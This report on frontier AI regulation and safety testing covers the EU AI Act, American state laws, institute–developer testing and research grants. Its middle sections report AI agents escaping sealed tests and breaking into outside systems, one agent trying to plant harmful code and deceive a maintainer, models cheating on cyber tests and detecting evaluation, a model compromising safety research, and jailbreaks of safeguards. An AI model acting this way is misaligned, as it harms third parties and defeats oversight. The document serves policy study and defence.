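Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 is binding whether or not a developer signs. A developer that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Office then mainly checks whether the developer is keeping its commitments. The Commission also has to take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A developer that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. In 2025 Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, though both still have to obey the Act.

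This arrangement has some protection against weakening. The Code's drafters cannot remove a duty from the Act, and if the Commission finds a code inadequate, it can write common rules itself. But the drafters can still narrow what a duty means in practice. For example, the second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved that risk to a list of risks to consider, without any vote in Parliament.

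Another weakness is that officials depend on what companies tell them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, described an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

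Since August 2026, the Commission has had powers that let it do some of this. Before then, it had to ask for access. OpenAI offered it a specialised cybersecurity model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. But The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to other frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

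The European Commission can now demand documents and information. If these are not enough to establish whether a developer complies, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how developers must provide access, how the Commission chooses those experts and how companies can respond to preliminary findings. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines for refusing access, supplying false information or breaking the main duties.

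Outside experts can start the process too. The Commission's Scientific Panel has 60 independent members, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, it can issue a "qualified alert", and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, as Isalia Stieffatre of Agence Europe reported. The panel can therefore raise a danger that the Code's drafters missed before the Code's next review.

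Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI developers in the EU, described the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative. The Commission's first formal requests for information showed that it now expected developers to have their documents ready and to have signed the Code or found another way to comply. The AI Office has also opened a complaints tool and a whistleblower channel, so it has some sources of information besides the companies.

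### Published safety frameworks in three American states

California took a different approach in SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The law requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, rather than follow a code written by the state. A developer that fails to follow its framework can face a civil fine. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

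| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
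| Who can go to court | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| State body receiving incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

*New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, reports that New York has already opened registration for large developers and describes the Illinois law as similar to the other two. Illinois adds a required annual independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

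A framework under SB 53 must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, how it protects unreleased model weights, when it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) contrasts this last requirement with the EU's law, which does not mention internal use explicitly. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months.

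Under this design the details can change very quickly because developers write them. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, and if they make an important change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Only the legislature can change the compute and revenue thresholds, though California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year. New York's new office can make regulations under the RAISE Act, so it has more scope to adjust reporting requirements without waiting for legislators.

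One objection is that this lets companies write their own rules. SB 53 specifies which subjects a framework must cover but not how strict its commitments must be. One developer could promise to halt a release if a model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, while another could promise only to "consider appropriate measures", and both would have a framework. Fines may encourage vaguer promises, since these are harder to break. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 already allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 allows such a clause as long as OpenAI publishes it.

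Publishing a framework does impose some discipline. Under SB 53, a Californian developer that ignores its own framework risks a lawsuit from the attorney general, whereas before it mainly risked embarrassment. Researchers can compare frameworks and point out which company has the weakest threshold. Employees can check the published promises against what happens at work, and the law protects some of them if they report a serious danger.

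In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The group could make its case without inside information because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model. OpenAI had also written the ambiguous wording itself, which shows how much a company gains from drafting its own obligations.

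The law covers only companies that earn more than $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of revenue, compared with the EU's limit of 3%. California and New York are also short of people to check developers' promises. Neither has a body comparable to the UK institute that could test a model to see whether its developer's risk assessment was right. Without one, an attorney general can notice a missing report but would struggle to find errors in one that was filed.

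### Agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026 two companies disclosed incidents that are a good test of the EU's design. Both involved AI agents, which are models that can take actions, such as running programs or using websites, to complete a task. On 21 July OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, found previously unknown software flaws, and used those flaws and stolen passwords to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to a security test, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

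Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported that three of its Claude models had entered the real systems of three other organisations without permission. The next day Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). The Commission's new enforcement powers took effect two days later.

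Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had told both the AI Office and the public about its incident. They argue that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. Brando Benifei, a leading member of the European Parliament on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported. Reports to the AI Office help officials but do not necessarily reach legislators or the public.

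The companies had also given the Commission documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said in October that its requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

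A Commission spokesperson later described more specific questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk's summary, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. On 6 December, four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. OpenAI had meanwhile moved from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that escaped, to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is much better at breaking into networks. The Commission has real formal powers, but so far it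 has used them more slowly than companies have developed new models.

The Commission may also find that it has no jurisdiction. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts a system into service. The European Commission's official guidance page, *Scope and objectives*, says these activities "are not subject to this regulation". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out that this leaves doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape before release.

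Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews interview with Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service, and said the law's drafters had not foreseen such cases. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there.

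The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exception probably does not help the Commission much. The Act defines the term as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its models to test themselves on Hugging Face.

The Commission has a better argument in the duty to assess and reduce risks. Pistillo, of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, noted that the Code requires developers to do this throughout a model's life, including during development before release. On this view, the Commission could ask whether the developer of a model covered by the Act had properly assessed the danger of running such a test, without regulating the test itself. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

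This argument is strongest for a model that was already on the EU market when it escaped, and weaker for an unreleased one. Pistillo argued that the Act may cover models that a company uses internally, for example to help build other models, unless the company developed them solely for scientific research. But even he said it does not cover testing before internal use. If the courts agree, a developer could run its most powerful new model in a poorly secured test environment and have fewer legal duties than a company that sells an older, weaker model.

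SB 53 has nearly the opposite gap. Its frameworks must cover internal use, so a company that breaks a published promise about securing a model may be fined even if it never releases that model. But California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe involving more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A loss of control that injures nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls, the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and it happened outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. No injuries have been reported from the July break-ins, so developers might not have to tell California about similar ones. Under the EU's Code, a serious cybersecurity breach alone requires a report within five days.

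Neither gap concerns the kind of detail lawmakers usually delegate. The Commission can change the compute threshold in months, and experts could probably revise the Code in less than a year. But the research exclusion is in the Act itself, so the European Parliament and the Council would have to pass an amendment to change it.

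## How do an institute and a developer test a model together?

Most joint tests of unreleased models take place under voluntary agreements, so the developer decides whether to allow a test. After the two sides agree, the developer gives the institute access to the model. The institute tests it and reports privately to the developer, which fixes problems before the institute tests again. The developer then releases the model and the findings are published, though testing can continue after release. The developer controls the model and the launch date, and the institute chooses the tests and judges the results.

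### The agreement

The US institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST, these gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and in return it planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The two institutes had agreed that April to test models jointly and share access to them. The UK institute signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft on testing in May 2026 (AISI keeps a dated list of its work).

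Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised the UK institute early access to their most advanced models. Six months later, three of the four leading developers had not provided early access to their newest models, according to press reports cited in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024). The problem continued in September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK institute access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

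### Levels of access

Once a developer agrees to a test, it decides how much the testers can see. Researchers often describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how far it extends beyond the finished product.

| Kind of access | What the developer provides | What testers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries (black-box) | The system that customers use | How the finished system responds, with its safeguards on |
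| Adjustable safeguards (grey-box) | Versions with some or all of the protections switched off | What the model is able to do, and which protection stops which attack |
| Internal information (grey-box) | Design documents, known weaknesses, live readings from the safeguards | Where further weaknesses are likely to be |
| Model internals (white-box) | Model weights, activity inside the model, sometimes training data | Whether the model has abilities that its answers do not reveal |

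The Ada Lovelace Institute found that in 2024 testers were usually limited to ordinary queries and could not examine the training data. This makes some results hard to interpret. If a model refuses to answer a dangerous question, it may be unable to answer, or its safeguards may be blocking the answer. An institute can only tell which by testing a version without safeguards.

By summer 2025 the institutes had much better access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both of them a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on the easiest version and then work up. They also received the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and live scores from Anthropic's classifiers. (A classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers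 and blocks dangerous ones.)

OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of unreleased safeguards and let it read the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have locked the testers out. Neither company listed model weights or training data among what it provided, so this was generous grey-box access.

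OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) points out a drawback of deeper access. Real attackers do not get design documents or a promise that they won't be banned, so an institute will find some weaknesses that outsiders would struggle to find. The resulting long list may make a product look worse than it is, but it is more useful for repairs because the developer learns about a weakness before a patient attacker finds it.

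### The tests

In an early joint test in autumn 2024, the two institutes evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that they ran separate but complementary tests on biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. Staff asked the model questions, gave it practical tasks to complete with software tools, had scientists examine its work, and tried to get round its safeguards. They then compared its scores with those of three other models.

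| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving an AI model (100% is the best human result) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are tiny. The two models that scored 32.5% and 35% were one challenge apart (13 and 14 out of 40). NIST warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

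On multiple-choice questions about biology research tasks, Sonnet did about as well as the comparison models and, in most cases, much worse than human experts. When the US institute gave it specialist biology software, its results improved and it sometimes beat the experts. A test without the software would have underestimated what a user with such software could do with the model.

Both institutes also got past the model's safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks worked in most cases in the American test, and the British testers could routinely bypass them. The institutes told Anthropic this, and Anthropic then released the model. NIST noted that other companies' models had the same problem and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse. In December 2024 the institutes tested a second model together, as described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

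More capable models have made the tests less reliable. The UK institute reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A model that gets the answer by a route the testers did not intend can score well without having the skill being tested. In another experiment, an AI agent in a sealed test environment identified the organisation running it and one of its operators. Such a model could also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a customer.

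Tests can also endanger outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test that went wrong at the UK institute in late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. The institute ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. In ten runs, the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other was with GPT-5.6 Sol.

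In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real harm. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

The developers had agreed to switch off their safeguards, but the institute designed the test and has accepted that its design was partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The institute had also allowed open internet access since models were much weaker, and had not reconsidered this soon enough. It is now restricting that access, adding live monitoring, and checking that each task can be solved as intended. Institutes that ask for models without safeguards need containment at least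 as good as they would expect from the developer.

### Reports, repairs and retests

The institute reports its findings to the developer privately, and the developer decides what to fix. In May 2025, the UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. Each time OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the institute attacked the new version. Staff met about once a week.

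OpenAI counted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses from this work. Some led to changes in the product, and others to better enforcement of OpenAI's rules or extra training for its classifiers. OpenAI did not say how many of the weaknesses it had fully fixed.

The US centre tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. It found two previously unknown flaws that could, in certain circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report, much faster than any law or technical standard could have required. This was possible because the people who found the flaws could speak directly to the engineers who fixed them.

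Other repairs take longer. In an early version of Anthropic's safeguards, the government testers found a "universal jailbreak", which is a technique that works for a wide range of forbidden requests. Blocking that technique alone would have left similar ones available, so Anthropic redesigned the safeguards. A retest matters because the developer may have stopped only the exact attack that the institute reported.

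By the end of the work with OpenAI, the UK institute considered the company's safeguards substantially stronger. Universal jailbreaks still existed, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and banned the account before the attack was ready.

Most of the evidence for these successes comes from the two companies, which published accounts on 12 September 2025. The UK institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that it received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and NIST credited the work with "concrete security improvements". But the institute and NIST both referred readers to the companies for the details, and a company has an incentive to write about the problems it solved.

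An institute and a developer can also disagree about how serious a weakness is. Ordinary software flaws have a widely used scoring system, but Anthropic acknowledged in summer 2026 that the industry had nothing similar for jailbreaks. It has proposed scoring them on how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task they work for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily other people could find the technique. Without a shared scale, a developer can treat a report as minor while a government treats it as an emergency, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

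### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of organisations that protect important software. The UK institute tested both before launch, and the results are in the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the models.

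The institute measured what Mythos 5 could do in a cyberattack. Mythos 5 completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview, and did not complete Cooling Tower. A new range, Doing Life, is similar to The Last Ones but has some basic defences. No model had completed Doing Life at that time, but Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model. The institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly protected business networks once it was inside them.

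It also tested how the model behaved. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes the institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as earlier versions to compromise safety research tasks. (The ratio alone does not show how common this was.)

The institute attacked Fable 5's cyber safeguards and within a few hours had a jailbreak that produced answers to single harmful questions. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a longer attack, but the institute could not reliably get the model to carry out a complete one. The institute described these as interim results from "a compressed testing window" and was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

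A week later, a peer raised this in the House of Lords. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the peer said the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including some that could reveal how to produce dangerous substances, "yet the model was released by Anthropic regardless". The peer asked whether the government would give the institute legal power to delay or prevent such launches.

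The peer was right about cyber safeguards. The institute's own findings confirm that it got past some of Fable 5's protections before the launch, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged on release day that the institute had "made progress" towards a universal jailbreak. But the findings on safeguards that Anthropic quoted are all about cyberattacks and do not support the claim about dangerous substances. At launch, Fable 5 passed most questions on biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The claim about Mythos 5's safeguards is also doubtful, because the institute's cyber test of that version measured its abilities.

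The minister did not dispute the peer's account. The minister replied that the institute had tested both models and that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on precautions. The minister made no promise about legal powers, and said the government continued to support existing regulators in dealing with AI risks in their own sectors.

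Anthropic's defence was that nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it could detect an attack before anyone used it widely, and it would keep customers' data for 30 days to help with this. That goal is reasonable, and the institute's failure to complete a long attack is some evidence that Anthropic was close to it. But Anthropic also wrote in the system card that it expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack" by leading experts. They lasted a few hours against attacks on single questions, and Anthropic could have waited to find out how long they would last against longer attacks, which nobody yet knew.

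The next serious report came from Amazon, whose researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique was minor because many weaker models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

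The US centre tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. The British findings had not stopped the launch, but a weakness Anthropic considered minor kept the model off the market for nearly three weeks. Agreeing beforehand which findings should delay a release would make both outcomes easier for the company and the public to predict.

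### What a short test can show

Critics often object that institutes get too little time to test models, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer from a model, and all 300 fail. If the safeguards break down at a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no breakdown in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is about 1%. At that rate, the safeguards would break down about 10,000 times in a million similar uses.

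The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 attempts cannot show this. For larger tests, a handy approximation is three divided by the number of attempts.

| Attempts without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The same arithmetic applies to tests of dangerous abilities, which usually have far fewer attempts because each one is expensive. A model that fails all ten attempts to complete a cyber range might still succeed about a quarter of the time. The UK institute was right to draw no strong conclusion from Mythos 5's failure to complete Cooling Tower.

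Running more attempts does not solve the problem if attackers behave differently from the testers. The calculation holds only if future uses resemble the test, but an attacker looks for one approach that works and then repeats it. An outside partner of Anthropic tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no answers to single harmful requests about cyberattacks. The UK institute, which developed its own jailbreak, got such answers within hours.

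Anthropic also paid members of the public to attack similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They made about 100,000 attempts, found no universal jailbreak, and got past the safeguards on only two tasks. The participants had to complete whole tasks and could not automate their attacks, so their results are not directly comparable with the institute's. Still, a large number of failed attempts does not prove that a skilled team would fail too.

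Time also affects how testers judge the flaws they have already found. When the US centre discovered the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, it first thought that attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, it found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. If testing had ended a little earlier, the centre might have reported the flaws as harmless.

The companies reply that testing no longer has to fit into a short period before release. OpenAI argued that continuing work "can go deeper and yield more value" than a single test, and its three months with the UK institute support this. Anthropic said it kept in daily contact with the institutes during critical phases, but the UK institute still did not have enough time with Fable 5's final safeguards. After the export controls, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models and their safeguards, and said its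 staff would work alongside the testers. An institute can also reduce the harm from a short test by stating how long it had, as the UK institute did with Fable 5, so that readers do not mistake an unfinished test for a clean result.

### When the tested model is not the released one

The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2024 of a "bait-and-switch" in which an institute tests one version of a model and the public gets another. This can happen even when a company is honest, because developers keep changing the model and the product around it until release and afterwards, and small changes to either can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably.

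In 2026, several outside tests of Anthropic's models covered something different from what people ended up using. The UK institute measured the cyber abilities of early versions of Mythos 5, before training had finished. Most of Anthropic's other outside testers attacked Opus 4.8 running safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5 itself. The institute tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, but Anthropic added a new classifier three weeks later, so its results no longer applied exactly to what the public was using.

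People who test a model after its release can have the same problem. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that when a question triggered Fable 5's safeguards in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead. In Claude Code, the company's programming tool, the switch appeared in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers who did not search the logs could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

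Testing an early version is still worthwhile, because the developer has more time to act on the results. Treating those results as findings about the finished product would be a mistake. A developer could give the institute a list of everything it changed after the main test, and the institute could then repeat its most important tests on the release version. Each published result should include the version tested, the safeguards that were active and the date. Adding these details would take little work and would let readers see how closely the tested system matched the one on sale.

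The Ada Lovelace Institute also argued that testing a model, even thoroughly, is little help in judging whether a product built on it is safe for users, because that depends on where and how they use it. The 2025 work partly addresses this objection, because the UK institute tested OpenAI's complete product as well as the model's individual answers, and found faults in how the product was set up. But an institute cannot examine every app that other companies build on a frontier model. Medical and financial regulators are better placed to judge products in their own sectors.

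### Testing after release

Once a model is released, an institute can test the version that people use. The two institutes did this with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026 and found that its cyber skills trailed those of the leading American models. Later tests can also include attacks that were unknown at launch. Government testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards both before and after deployment.

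Repairs are less certain after a model is released. A company can add a classifier to a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot repair every copy, because users keep the ones they have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more important for open-weight models, but their developers are often in countries where the British and American institutes have no agreement.

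### What the public finds out

Publication usually comes last, and some results never reach the public. The institutes published their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after its release, and the UK institute left out its biology findings. The delay for o1 was 13 days. Fable 5's results appeared in Anthropic's system card on the day of release. Customers could read them before using the model, but only because Anthropic chose to publish an unflattering account of its safeguards.

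The public may not know which models an institute has tested. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked the British government whether its institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not say, citing "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can.

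Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers, particularly before the developer has fixed the weakness. Companies would share less about their safeguards if they expected rivals to read what they shared. According to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, the UK institute also keeps some methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare for the test, and it does not certify any system as safe.

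None of these reasons justifies keeping secret the fact that a test took place. If an institute does not name the models it has tested, a developer can refuse access without anyone outside government noticing, and the risk of embarrassment is one of the few pressures on a company in a voluntary system. Publishing only combined results has a similar weakness. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the institute's review of two years of testing found safeguards improving, but every system tested remained open to some form of bypass. The review also found that protection varied between companies, which is of limited use to a customer who wants to know which company's is weakest.

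An institute could publish a short record for every model without helping attackers. It would list the test dates, the model version, the kind of access, the general type and severity of any weakness, and whether a retest confirmed the repair. It would also note if the developer refused access or released the model before testing was complete. The institute could keep the methods private until the developer repaired the weakness, or permanently if they would still be dangerous after the repair.

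## How should institutes work with researchers outside the companies?

An institute that tests a model with its developer sees things outsiders do not, but it works to the developer's timetable and often cannot publish everything it learns. Researchers in universities, charities and small companies have more freedom. They can spend two years on a question that no product launch depends on, repeat an experiment a developer has announced, and publish a result that embarrasses the developer or the institute.

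Many of these researchers also have knowledge that institutes are short of. A microbiologist can tell whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, and a security researcher can recognise an attack that real criminals would use. University researchers worked with the UK institute's staff on a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, which *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) counted among the institute's achievements.

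Most outside researchers have access only to the products companies sell and have little computing power, and a company's terms of use may forbid the tests they want to run. An institute can help with all three problems.

### Money and computing power

The UK institute's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. Its funding grew from £15 million at its launch in July 2025 to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, several charities and an Australian government department. Canada's institute also backs the project.

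Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get cloud computing time, and Amazon's contribution at the launch was worth up to £5 million, according to Government Transformation's *UK leads global push on safe AI with £15m Alignment Project*. The institute lends some projects one of its experts to discuss ideas with.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13, with an average grant of roughly £450,000. The recipients include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and a Stanford team trying to make the results of training more predictable.

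The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes how it chose which teams to fund. Staff first judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted applicant then spent about four weeks improving the full proposal with a "research sponsor". A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the finished version, and each funder could also score it against its own criteria. Successful teams are normally paid monthly in arrears after reporting on their milestones, which is harder for a small team without savings than for a university.

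One early result came from a team at Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined a method on which researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI had published. Before a model learns to act as an assistant, its developer trains it on many documents about the principles it should follow, hoping that it will later apply them in situations its training never covered.

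The team invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. In new cases where the fair choice was not the cheapest, the models that had read about the charter chose fairly 90% of the time. When the team repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour the cheapest crew, that figure fell to 13%.

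In ordinary conversation, though, the two versions described and endorsed the charter about equally. A tester who only asked them about their principles would have missed the change, so the finding is useful to any institute that tests model behavior.

The experiment was limited because the setting was simple and fictional, and the team mostly trained one model for each condition. Baines and colleagues also expect that frontier developers have better methods unknown to outsiders, and they ask companies to be more open about their research.

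The researchers could do this work only because some companies publish their model weights. The largest model they used had 110 billion parameters and was trained on at most two billion tokens in the first stage of the experiment. By the usual formula, that took no more than 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, less than a seven-thousandth of the EU's threshold for the most capable models. A grant can pay for that much computing, but it doesn't give researchers the right to retrain Claude or GPT.

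The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the institute's two smaller programmes. The Challenge Fund offers universities and non-profit organisations £50,000 to £200,000 for work on subjects such as cyberattacks and the safeguards on AI models. Systemic Safety Grants funded 20 projects on the effects of AI spreading through hospitals, financial markets and power grids.

Researchers cannot count on continued funding. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Professors deciding whether to take on a doctoral student for four years need more notice of such changes.

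### Shared testing software

In May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, which gives outsiders the same basic testing software as the institute. A test written in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the tasks and, where there is one, the right answer. The solver controls how the model works on them, including its instructions, tools and number of attempts. The scorer marks the result by comparing text, running a program or using another model to judge it. Inspect can also confine the model to an isolated environment, and it logs what the model wrote and did.

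Governments, companies and academics all use Inspect and its companion tools, according to Beaumont. One of those tools, ControlArena, is for experiments on restraining models that may be trying to misbehave. METR moved its time-horizon measurements from its own software to Inspect in January 2026. Outsiders also contribute to Inspect. Arcadia Impact, for example, helped build a public collection of ready-made tests.

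Suppose a university in Seoul reports that a model solves 62% of a set of cyber tasks, while an institute in London gets 48%. If each wrote its own software, somebody would have to compare two unfamiliar programs to find out why the results differ. If both used Inspect, they could exchange the test files and logs, and might see within an hour that the university had allowed three attempts at each task and the institute only one. Either could then rerun the test with the other's settings.

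Two institutes could, however, run the same Inspect file and still get results that are hard to compare, because they may choose different settings or use different techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) lists testing software among the things that institutes could share at very low risk. It suggests that institutes might prefer to withhold their techniques for improving performance, because rivals could use them to build stronger systems.

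If everybody relies on one program, a fault in how it marks answers would affect many laboratories at once. Institutes could guard against this by paying an outside group to repeat a few important tests with different software.

### People

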